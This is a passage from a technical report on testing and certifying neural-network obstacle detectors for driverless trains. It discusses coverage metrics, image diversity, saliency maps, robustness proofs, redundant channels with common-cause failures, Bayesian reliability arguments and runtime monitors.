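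Generators may also be worst at drawing rare things. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) examined 600 generated pictures of buildings and ornaments. The generators were significantly less likely to get all four pictures right for rare terms, such as "pendentive", than for common ones. Prompts that produced accurate pictures also seemed to produce less varied ones. Neither result concerns obstacles on a track, but both would matter there. Low variety would weaken a test, because sixteen nearly identical pictures of a person in snow provide little more evidence than one.

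How much these faults matter depends on the purpose of the test. If 11 per cent of the pictures for each subgroup show no obstacle, a search for weak subgroups would still find one that the detector always misses. But a perfect detector would appear to miss 11 per cent of the obstacles in every subgroup, so nobody could use these pictures to show that its miss rate is below 4 per cent. A person could remove the faulty pictures by eye, which is manageable in a search because only the worst subgroups need checking. The 20 worst of the 1,230 minivan subgroups contain just 320 pictures in total.

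#### Do the failures recur on real photographs?

In the snowplough case, a newer network, ConvNeXt-B, labelled only 1 per cent of the generated pictures as snowploughs, compared with 25 per cent for VGG16. Metzen and colleagues infer that most of the pictures did show minivans, since another network recognised them. They then used CLIP to find real photographs that matched the description, checked them by hand and kept 16. VGG16 labelled 8 of these as snowploughs, so the generator alone did not cause the error.

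ConvNeXt-B, however, labelled 6 of the 16 real photographs as snowploughs. With so few photographs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate is wide, from about 15 to 65 per cent, but even the lower end is far above the 1 per cent measured on generated pictures. The researchers' selection method may have favoured difficult photographs, and they would need real photographs of ordinary minivans to establish how much the colour and the snow contributed. Still, a tester who relied on the generated pictures would have concluded that ConvNeXt-B almost never makes this error.

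Failure on generated pictures can therefore give a tester good reason to stage an encounter, but success on them is weak evidence that the real subgroup is safe. If PromptAttack ranks people lying in snow among the worst subgroups, the railway can put a dummy on the track and run the 74 tests. If the subgroup ranks well, an assessor who considers it dangerous should still ask for them.

### Conditions nobody listed

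Suppose the experts list weather, light, location, clothing, posture and distance, but nobody considers that a welding torch beside the track could dazzle the camera. The tests can cover every combination on the list without including a welding torch. If one appears in a recorded encounter, the tester will file the image under "clear weather, night", and the Good-Turing estimate will not count it as a new kind.

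Clustering can reveal an unlisted condition if the failures are already in the data, and UNBOX can if the condition is easy to put into words. PromptAttack can't reveal unlisted conditions. Even for listed ones, its developers acknowledge that some arrangements of objects are hard to describe and that the generator may not be able to draw some groups. A 2023 review of road-traffic scenarios, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found no automated method that covered the real world completely. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448.

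*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown dangers may cost too much if there are very many rare ones. If 10,000 different conditions each affect one encounter in a million, and the detector fails in all of them, together they cause a miss in 1 per cent of encounters. A random sample of 367,702 encounters would include about 3,100 of these conditions. If the supplier repaired them all, the miss rate would still be about 0.69 per cent, and each further repair would lower it by only one in a million.

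An upper confidence limit from a random sample of actual operation covers conditions that nobody has listed. Staged and generated tests cannot provide such a limit, because people stage only what they have thought of.

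## Does access to the network's internals reveal more?

Nobody had listed the welding torch as a test condition, so no test included one. A tester who can see inside the network doesn't have to rely only on a list of conditions. They can also check which nodes the test images activated, map the pixels that influenced an answer, or try to prove that the answer stays the same for images nobody has taken. These methods require the supplier's cooperation, so a railway needs to know whether they expose failures that black-box tests miss.

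### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. This measure is useless for a neural network because every image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of the network's nodes that at least one test image activates. Huang and colleagues count a node as activated unless its value is negative and the network replaces it with zero. Other definitions set a higher threshold.

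A small example from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, shows how little full coverage can mean. The network has two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three nodes. The nodes of the first layer compute

4x + y,  −2y,  y − x

Call the results a, b and c, with negative values replaced by zero. The nodes of the second layer compute

2a − 7b + c,  3a + 6b − 5c,  −a + 4b + 9c

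The input (0, 1) produces 1, −2 and 1 in the first layer and 3, −2 and 8 in the second. The input (0, −1) produces −1, 2 and −1 in the first layer and −14, 12 and 8 in the second. Each of the six nodes is positive for at least one of the inputs, so these two tests achieve 100 per cent neuron coverage.

Real networks can be almost as easy to cover. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports an experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits achieved close to 100 per cent coverage of a classifier but missed several kinds of incorrect behaviour. Similarly, 25 photographs of people in orange vests might give high coverage of an obstacle detector and still miss some of its faults.

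### A stricter criterion from aviation

Sun and colleagues looked for a stricter measure in aviation, where developers test the most critical software by a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that every condition can change the decision by itself. Suppose a train brakes if its camera or its radar reports an obstacle and the obstacle is on the train's own track. Four tests are enough:

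| Test | Camera reports | Radar reports | Own track | Train brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the camera, tests 3 and 4 only in the radar, and tests 1 and 4 only in the track.

Sun and colleagues treat each node in a network as a decision and the nodes in the previous layer as its conditions. Their sign-sign coverage counts pairs of nodes in neighbouring layers. Two inputs cover a pair if changing from one input to the other switches both nodes on or off, but switches no other node in the earlier node's layer. In the small network, the inputs (1, −0.2) and (0, −1) do this. The first layer changes from 3.8, 0.4 and −1.2 to −1, 2 and −1, so only its first node switches. In the next layer, the first node falls from 4.8 to −14 and the third rises from −2.2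 to 8, so both switch too.

That covers two of the nine pairs. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 nodes have a million pairs, so 25 images will cover only a small fraction of them. Sun and colleagues define three further criteria, one of which covers cases where the later node switches but no node in the earlier layer does.

The analogy with aviation is weaker than it looks because no requirement states when a particular node in the middle of a network should be active. By contrast, the conditions in the braking rule have a known meaning, so an engineer can use the requirements to work out what the train should do in each of the four tests. A tester who covers a new pair of nodes has made the network do something new, but still needs a label to know whether the network classified the image correctly.

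### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Several groups have checked whether tests with higher coverage are better. *D-Score* (2023) reports that, in earlier evaluations, raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the quality of networks did not improve steadily when they were retrained on image sets with increasing coverage. It also confirms that searches guided by gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output, uncover defects more effectively than searches guided by coverage.

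Gradients are also computed from the network's weights, so the 2022 result is evidence against coverage as a way of using the internals, but not against access to them.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison with a black-box alternative. It covers six combinations of four public image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, clothes, and small photographs of animals and vehicles) and five types of network.

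They grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, since fifty nearly identical misses may have one cause. They formed the clusters much as SAFE does, using 512 features per image from the network VGG-16 together with the correct label and the wrong one.

To check whether images in the same cluster shared a cause of failure, they retrained two of the networks with 85 per cent of the images from one cluster and tested them on the rest. Both networks had failed on all these images before. After retraining, one classified about 67 per cent of the test images correctly and the other 69 per cent. The first network got only 28 per cent right in the other clusters, so images in the same cluster seem to share a cause more often than images in different ones.

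#### Measuring the diversity of images

The black-box alternative to coverage is to choose test images that differ from one another as much as possible. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured this with geometric diversity. Each image becomes a row of VGG-16 features in a table V, and the diversity of the set S is

G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns exchanged, and det is the determinant. For two images, the result is the squared area of the parallelogram that their rows span. With only two features per image, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1, while the similar rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.01. Two identical images give zero. A set with more images than features also gives zero, so large sets need a layer of VGG-16 with enough features.

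The researchers drew 60 random sets of images from each collection at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000). They checked whether the sets with higher diversity or higher coverage also contained more faults. With six combinations and five set sizes, they tested each measure 30 times for a significant positive correlation.

| Measure | Access needed | Significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | Images only | 30 of 30 |
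| Neuron coverage | Activations | 2 of 30 |
| Four refinements of neuron coverage | Activations | 2 to 5 of 30 each |
| Two measures of how unusual an image is compared with the training data | Activations and training data | 3 and 0 of 30 |

Together, the coverage criteria produced 18 significant results out of 210. Chance alone would produce about five, so coverage may be related to faults, but too weakly to guide a tester. The full tables in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* (Aghababaeyan, 2024) show three other correlations that were significant in the wrong direction.

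Geometric diversity did better but was not a strong predictor. Its correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39, so it explains roughly 6 to 15 per cent of the variation in how the sets rank by number of faults. More diverse sets tend to contain more kinds of error, but in preliminary experiments neither diversity nor coverage was significantly related to the share of misclassified images.

The study also left out sign-sign coverage, the criterion closest to aviation practice. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran it on one network, their results differed from the original ones, and the program failed on the other networks.

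#### Is the diversity measure really black-box?

Geometric diversity uses the internals of VGG-16, a neural network that anyone can download. The tester needs no access to the internals of the supplier's classifier and does not even have to run it to choose the images, so the method counts as black-box testing.

Another problem is that VGG-16 supplied both the features for measuring diversity and most of the features for grouping the misses into faults. Sets that are diverse in these features may reach more clusters simply because largely the same features define the clusters. The researchers checked whether sets that reached many clusters of ordinary test images also contained more faults, and found no positive link. This makes the problem less likely, but grouping the misses with a different network would be a better check.

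They also discarded misses that did not fit any cluster. A person lying across the rails in snow at dusk might well be one of these, so the results apply to recurring faults and hardly at all to rare cases.

A railway with 10,000 photographs and money to label 400 could sensibly use geometric diversity to choose the 400. But if everyone in the 10,000 photographs wears an orange vest, everyone in the 400 will too. The chosen images are also not a random sample, so the detector's miss rate on them cannot be taken as its miss rate in service.

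### Heat maps of influential pixels

Unlike coverage, which describes a whole set of tests, a saliency map describes a single answer, usually as a coloured heat map over the image. Such maps drew attention to the left-right markers in the COVID-19 X-rays.

Delzer and Bender (2026) explain one common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The method starts with the final value for a label and divides it among the nodes of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. For example, if two nodes contributed 3 and 1 to the value for "obstacle" and a constant of −2 brought the total to 2, the nodes receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The method repeats this division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose relevances again add up to 2.

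In one example, a network was trained to recognise smiling faces, and most of the smiling faces in the training data had a bold watermark in the corner. The heat maps clearly marked the watermark, and in some pictures the network did not use the mouth at all. A tester could have noticed this without suspecting the watermark beforehand.

A detector's reliance on orange vests would be hard to spot in a heat map, because the map highlights the torso of the person on the track, which is where an assessor hopes to see it. The map shows where the influential pixels are, but not whether their colour or their shape mattered. Delzer and Bender point out the same difficulty for colour casts and background textures, which overlap in the image.

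*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which some methods produced plausible-looking saliency maps even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A convincing map is therefore weak evidence that a network works as the map suggests.

Kang and colleagues use a more direct method with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them as a list. Their network uses 196 patches. They delete one patch at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct label falls. Then they divide the largest fall caused by a patch outside the object by the largest fall caused by a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests a spurious correlation.

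A black-box tester can approximate this by painting over each patch in grey, but the network may then react to the grey square. Deleting the patch avoids that problem and requires only that the supplier let the tester remove patches from the list. The ratio would flag a detector that relies on the shadow beside a person, but not one that relies on the person's vest, because the vest is inside the box drawn around the person.

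#### Sorting thousands of heat maps

A person can't inspect the heat map for every test image, so spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar maps and the person looks at a few from each group. When Delzer and Bender coloured half of the zeros in a collection of handwritten digits red, the maps fell into two clear groups, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

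They then tried SpRAy on harder cases. Each collection had 1,000 images, and the smallest groups, in which the spurious cue pointed to the wrong label, had ten. SpRAy separated the groups almost perfectly in simple pictures of a small square, where the cue was the background's brightness. In one set of watermarked portraits, only six of the 30 images it put into one of the small groups belonged there. It produced no usable groups when the cue for blond hair was the person's sex.

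Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw most of the groups by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and doubted that someone who did not know would have got the same results.

In some of the failures, SpRAy picked out features other than the cue under study. Among microscope images of tissue, it singled out a few with a black bar across them, all of which had the same label. Among the portraits used for hair colour, it grouped the images by background colour. Both may have been real correlations that nobody had planned. The researchers had no labels to check whether the networks relied on them, although a black-box tester could have checked the first by adding black bars to other images.

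### Repairing shortcuts with very little data

Delzer and Bender mainly set out to compare methods for correcting a network after it has learned a shortcut. They deliberately made the task hard. Of 1,000 images, they used 800 for training and 200 for choosing settings, so a small group had eight images in the first set and two in the second. A fifth collection contained 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles and had a natural shortcut. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size is not a valid criterion for growth.

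Delzer and Bender compared five methods:

- DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups on which it does badly.
- P-ClArC finds the pattern of activations that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to that pattern.
- CFKD generates counterfactual images that change the network's answer. An expert labels them, and the network trains on those in which only the cue has changed.

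The table shows average accuracy over the four groups in each collection, for the versions in which the cue matched the label in 98 per cent of images and for the follicles.

| Images (spurious cue) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
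| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue (colour cast) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine comparisons, some of which used versions with a weaker correlation. In one of those versions, with the tissue images, it brought no improvement.

Bender helped to develop CFKD, so an independent repetition would be welcome. The "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data, which a railway would not have. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, while its developers recommend using images that the network has not seen.

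The other four methods also need to know which images contain the cue. When SpRAy supplied this information for the follicles, DFR's score fell from 82.7 to 76.1 per cent. RR-ClArC's score fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, which was worse than leaving the network unchanged.

These results are good evidence that a supplier with the weights can repair a known shortcut even with few counterexamples, but they are no evidence that the weights are needed to find it. The uncorrected tissue classifier scored 99 per cent on the images used to choose its settings and 55.3 per cent on a test set with equal groups. That comparison uses only outputs, but whoever built the test set had to know which groups to balance.

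### What a robustness proof covers

Black-box tests and heat maps both deal with images that somebody has put through the network. Formal verification can cover images that nobody has. A verification program takes one image x and tries to prove that the label is the same for every image x′ with

|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

The small network from before shows how such a proof works. Suppose its second layer is the last and its third node stands for "obstacle". For the input (0, 1), the three final values are 3, −2 and 8, so the answer is "obstacle". Now let both inputs vary by up to 0.1. The first-layer node 4x + y must then lie between 0.5 and 1.5, −2y stays negative, and y − x lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Passing these ranges on to the second layer gives

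1.8 to 4.2,  −4.5 to 0.5,  5.7 to 10.3

The lowest possible value for "obstacle", 5.7, is above the highest possible value for either alternative, so the network classifies all of the infinitely many inputs in the region as "obstacle".

With a variation of 0.15, the ranges for the first and third nodes become 1.2 to 4.8 and 4.55 to 11.45. They overlap, so the proof fails, but the label is still safe because the first node cannot reach its highest value at the same point where the third reaches its lowest. The quick method does not account for this connection. An exact method can, but it has to consider the cases where a node is on and where it is off separately. Thirty undecided nodes can produce more than a billion combinations, so exact proofs require a lot of computation in large networks.

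Faster programs extend such proofs to larger networks, but the proofs still cover only images within ε of a given photograph. If ε is 2 of a pixel's 256 brightness levels, the region around a photograph of a man in an orange vest includes slightly noisy copies of it but not a photograph of the same man in a grey coat, which would change hundreds of pixels by far more than two levels. A detector could therefore be proved robust around every photograph in the supplier's collection even if it relies entirely on vests.

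The proof also needs a photograph to start from, so it cannot cover a person lying in snow if nobody has photographed one. It establishes only that the label stays the same, so if the detector misses a child in fog, a proof may show that it also misses the child in every slightly altered copy of the photograph.

Formal verification is valuable against tampering like the change to a few pixels of a red traffic light, if ε is large enough to include the attack. It adds very little for shortcuts and rare cases. Engineers can define the region differently, for instance as all brightness levels between dusk and noon, but a black-box tester can run the classifier at a thousand of those levels and will probably find any wide range where the classifier fails.

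### Testing the value of access

Having the weights most clearly helps testers search for failures faster and repair the ones they find. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps them find shortcuts that nobody suspected. SpRAy can expose a simple cue but struggled with complex ones, and UNBOX, which used only the output probabilities, did nearly as well as a white-box method. The case for access is weakest for measuring coverage, where a measure that needs only the images did better.

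None of these comparisons varied only the testers' access while keeping the faults and resources the same. The blind trial with planted shortcuts proposed earlier could do this with a few changes. The organisers would give each flawed detector to two teams of similar skill and choose one team at random to receive the weights as well. Both teams would have the same budget for photographs, labels, computing and working hours. The team with the weights would have to analyse them within that budget, which matters because methods such as SpRAy need a lot of adjustment.

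The planted faults should include both failures on rare cases and shortcuts. For example, one detector might miss only people lying in snow, and another might output "clear" whenever a small yellow sticker is in view.

The comparison depends on the faults that only one team finds. Suppose the organisers plant 60 faults. Both teams find 25, only the team with the weights finds 10, only the team without them finds 2, and both miss the remaining 23. If access made no difference, each of the 12 faults found by only one team would be equally likely to be found by either. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then occur in about 4 per cent of trials, so this result would be fairly good evidence that the weights help.

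A railway should still check what kinds of faults the ten are. If they all involve yellow stickers, access to the weights is worth demanding where sabotage is a concern, but the trial gives no reason to expect that access would reveal a failure to recognize a person lying in the snow.

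## How far can different kinds of evidence be combined?

If a railway cannot show that one detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000, it can install several weaker detectors and rely on them not to miss the same obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues apply this idea to the driverless freight train. They combine channels that each miss about 4 per cent of obstacles, and calculate a hazard rate far below the tolerable 10⁻⁷ per hour.

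### From a 4 per cent miss rate to a tolerable hazard rate

A channel consists of a camera and the software that interprets its images. Two channels form a module. One of them uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, though two differently trained networks would also be acceptable. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses only the obstacles that both channels miss. If the channels fail independently, the probability of this is

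0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives unusable images, twice in 24 hours. A single module would then fail dangerously about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, more than 1,000 times the tolerable rate. (They print 6 × 10⁻⁵ at this point, which does not follow from their own inputs, but the slip does not affect the final result.)

The complete detector has three such modules, and the train continues only if all three agree that the track is clear. A dangerous failure therefore requires all six channels to miss the obstacle:

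2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 290 times better than required. Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors and in the voters that compare the results, and found that these hardly matter next to the errors in perception. The calculation rests on the following assumptions:

- The two channels of a module have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring.
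- The program code contains no dangerous errors, because engineers have developed it to the strictest railway safety level.
- In fog, snow or a sandstorm, at least one channel notices that its images are useless, and the train stops.
- In all other conditions, the six channels miss obstacles independently of one another.
- Each channel really does miss no more than 4 per cent of obstacles in service.

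The design also produces more false alarms, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel independently detected an obstacle in 2 per cent of scenes with an empty track, at least one would do so in 11 per cent of them.

If the six channels miss independently, they can be tested separately, which takes far fewer encounters. At two encounters a day, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six to miss together in 1.2 of every million encounters. Showing this directly with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss. Checking that each channel misses no more than about 4 per cent takes only a few thousand.

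### Why separate detectors fail together

Suppose 1 per cent of scenes are hard, perhaps because a low sun shines into the camera, and each channel misses 90 per cent of the obstacles in them. In the other scenes it misses 3.1 per cent, so its average is still 4 per cent. Within each type of scene the channels fail independently. The probability that all six miss is then

0.01 × 0.9⁶ + 0.99 × 0.031⁶ ≈ 0.005

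instead of 0.000000004. The train would fail dangerously about once in 2,300 hours, or roughly every three months of continuous running. This is a common-cause failure, because the same sun defeats every channel at the same time.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect for ordinary software in 1985. Let θ be the probability that a separately developed version fails on a particular input. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

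E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability of a joint failure if the versions failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so two separately developed versions fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. In the example, the variance raises the probability that both channels miss from 0.0016 to 0.0091.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 versions of one program, written separately at two universities. Across a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a few types of fault caused most of the joint failures. Programmers with the same training and reference material tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Networks can share faults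 for a similar reason if their developers train them on the same few collections of railway images.

Using different development methods can help. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replaced the variance with a covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. This supports pairing a network with conventional image processing, but a dark figure at dusk may still be hard for both.

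### How much dependence the design can tolerate

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a beta-binomial model for sensors with dependent errors, in which the probability of a miss varies smoothly between scenes. The table compares this model with the two-type model of easy and hard scenes. The average miss rate of a channel is 4 per cent in every row.

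| Model | Correlation between two channels | All six miss | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Beta-binomial | 0.01 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Beta-binomial | 0.1 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 hard scene in 10,000 | 0.002 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 hard scene in 100 | 0.19 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

If 1 scene in 10,000 is hard, the correlation between two channels is almost zero, but the train's hazard rate is still 44 times the tolerable rate. A tester who compared two channels would find about 16.7 joint misses in 10,000 encounters, instead of the 16 expected under independence, and would need more than a million encounters to distinguish the two rates. The design meets its target only if fewer than about 1 scene in 440,000 is hard.

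Gleirscher and colleagues propose a different check. For each image, the tester identifies the pixels that each channel relied on, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are statistically connected. This is a poor substitute for counting joint misses. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the person, so their sets would be connected even if their errors were not. Two channels may also rely on different parts of the image and still both miss someone in a grey coat.

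### Shared errors in current detectors

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often different detectors are wrong about the same object. They used images from a driving simulator and counted false alarms as well as missed objects. One detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects. When they added four detectors of other designs, all five were wrong on the same 4.4 per cent of objects. If each had an error rate of 19.4 per cent and they failed independently, the figure would be 0.03 per cent.

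Adding a second network helped much more when its design differed from the first. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which belong to the same family, were both wrong on 15.6 per cent of objects, so the second network added little. Pairing YOLOv8n with FCOS, which has a different design, reduced the shared errors to 7.8 per cent. Running YOLOv8n on images from five cameras, placed 30 centimetres apart, left shared errors on 9.7 per cent of objects. Extra cameras of the same type reduced shared errors less than running different networks on one image, although some of the off-centre cameras did not have a clear view of every object.

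These results come from a simulated road and mix two kinds of error, so they do not show how often the networks would miss the same obstacle on a railway. They are still strong evidence against assuming that networks make errors independently merely because they have different names or designs.

A human checking the same camera picture might miss some of the same obstacles. Researchers measure this overlap with error consistency, which is 0 if two observers' successes and failures coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they coincide completely. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with people. In the example with 1 hard scene in 100, the value for two channels is only 0.19. The people and models in *LAION-C* were classifying unusual images rather than looking for obstacles, so a railway would need its own measurement before counting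 a remote operator as an independent channel.

One summary measure can make redundancy look better than it is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the improvement a group of programs achieves divided by the improvement expected if their failures were independent. The six channels with 1 hard scene in 100 would achieve 87 per cent, because they reduce the miss rate from 4 to 0.5 per cent, but they would miss obstacles together more than a million times as often as independent channels.

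Adding a different type of sensor can remove some common causes of failure. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) combines a camera with microphones to detect approaching hazards hidden from view. As the researchers degraded the images, hazard awareness based on vision alone fell to 0.03, while the combined system stayed above 0.87. But at an operating point that detected 88 per cent of hidden approaches, the acoustic warning produced about 107 false alarms per hazard-free hour. Microphones also can't detect silent obstacles, such as a tree that has already fallen. Peleska and colleagues would add radar or laser sensors to the train to lower the hazard rate further, but a tester would also have to measure how often these sensors and the cameras miss the same obstacle.

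### Starting from a cautious belief

Evidence from design and verification can also reduce the number of tests needed. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the part of a prior belief that they can defend, then calculates the lowest confidence compatible with that belief and the test results. Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose this method for neural networks in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

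Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value p. The assessor does not say how the belief is distributed below ε or above it. The most pessimistic choice puts all of θ exactly at ε, and all the remaining probability just above p. After n independent encounters without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is at most p is at least

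θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the detector working alone, p is 1 in 10,000. The table shows how many clean encounters give 95 per cent confidence if ε is 1 in 100,000.

| Prior belief that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

An ordinary test that uses no prior belief takes about 30,000 encounters. The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the assessor does not specify, but it takes θ as given, so an assessor who starts with 95 per cent belief does not need to test the detector at all.

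Leaving details of the prior open can greatly increase the number of failure-free tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a claim of about 99 per cent confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. When they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst within each range, the number rises to 46,861. An assessor who chooses a uniform prior because it seems neutral is therefore assuming a good deal about very low failure rates.

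#### Can anyone justify the prior?

Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the prior from formal verification. They imagine all possible inputs as points on a line, with a region around each test point that is proven safe. If the regions cover 99 per cent of the inputs that occur in use, the error rate is at most 1 per cent. The assessor then lowers their confidence in this bound because the verification program may be faulty, or a region may include inputs with a different correct label.

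How much to lower it is a matter of judgement, which Zhao and colleagues call an open challenge. They argue that every decision based on a safety case involves such a judgement, and that their method at least makes it explicit. Critics can accept this and still object that making a judgement explicit doesn't make it less of a guess. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of very high reliability need priors that strongly influence the result.

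A record of earlier detectors could replace some of the guesswork. Suppose 40 detectors were designed and verified by the same procedure, and later tests showed that 36 of them met the target ε. An assessor might then start out 90 per cent confident that a new detector from that procedure meets it, or about 79 per cent confident to allow for the small number of detectors. To show that it met the target, each earlier detector would need about 300 encounters without a failure for an ε of 1 in 100, and about 300,000 for an ε of 1 in 100,000. The approach is therefore practical for a channel that is allowed to miss 4 per cent of obstacles, but hardly practical for a detector working alone.

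The tests must also be independent, given the true miss rate. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported a belief that dependence between successive demands was negligible when failures were rare, but called for more study. According to Salako and Muhammad, other research has since shown that even small departures from independence can matter considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) presents cases with weak prior evidence in which further successes eventually reduce conservative confidence. A long run without failures may mean that the detector is good, or that the tests are so similar that they keep repeating the same success. Unless the assessor has grounds to rule out the second explanation, the run can make it more likely.

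### Using proofs to tighten a statistical limit

A formal proof can also reduce the uncertainty that remains after testing. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, start from a general limit on the true error rate R:

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

If a network makes 5 errors in 100 independent tests, its true error rate is at most 17.2 per cent, with a 5 per cent probability that this limit is wrong. If a proof shows that the network makes no errors in some region of inputs, only inputs outside that region can contribute to the true error rate. Walker and Lomuscio calculate that a region containing 21 per cent of the inputs would halve the probability that the same limit is wrong, from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

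For counting missed obstacles, a better formula lowers the upper limit more than the proof does. The exact binomial method used earlier gives an upper limit of 10.2 per cent for the same 5 errors in 100 tests, with no verification. The general limit is much higher because it also covers errors that vary in size, such as a wrong distance.

A simpler way for a railway to use a proof is to test only the inputs the proof does not cover. Suppose a tenth of all encounters lie in a proven region. To show an overall miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 27,000 encounters without a miss outside that region, instead of 30,000 drawn from all encounters. If the tester has already drawn 30,000 encounters at random and found no misses, the proof does not lower the limit on the miss rate, because the tests inside the region only confirmed what the proof had established.

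The developer must fix the network's weights before the test, and the choice of region must not depend on the test images. The label must be correct throughout the region, not just constant. The tester also needs to know how often inputs from the region occur in use. Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating this from a separate random sample and using the lower end of the confidence interval.

That last condition rules out most camera images for now, because a new photograph from a moving train will almost never be close enough to an existing photograph to fall inside the region proven around it. If none of 3,000 new photographs falls inside any proven region, the cautious estimate of the proven regions' share of the total probability is zero, and the proofs have no effect on the limit. Walker and Lomuscio expect to need regions with about a tenth of the total probability, and leave the practical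 application to future work.

### Monitors that check the classifier in service

A runtime monitor checks the classifier while the train is moving. One kind rejects images that differ too much from the training data, as SMIRK's safety cage does. Another kind accepts the image but checks the answer by a different method.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, built a monitor of the second kind for three similar-looking shunting signs, one of which means stop while the other two allow the train to pass. A neural network finds a sign and passes the image, the sign's location and the proposed label to the monitor. The monitor looks for two separate shapes of similar size, then checks that their angle is within 18 degrees of the value expected for that label. These rules are simple enough that engineers might eventually prove the program correct, though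 Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet done so.

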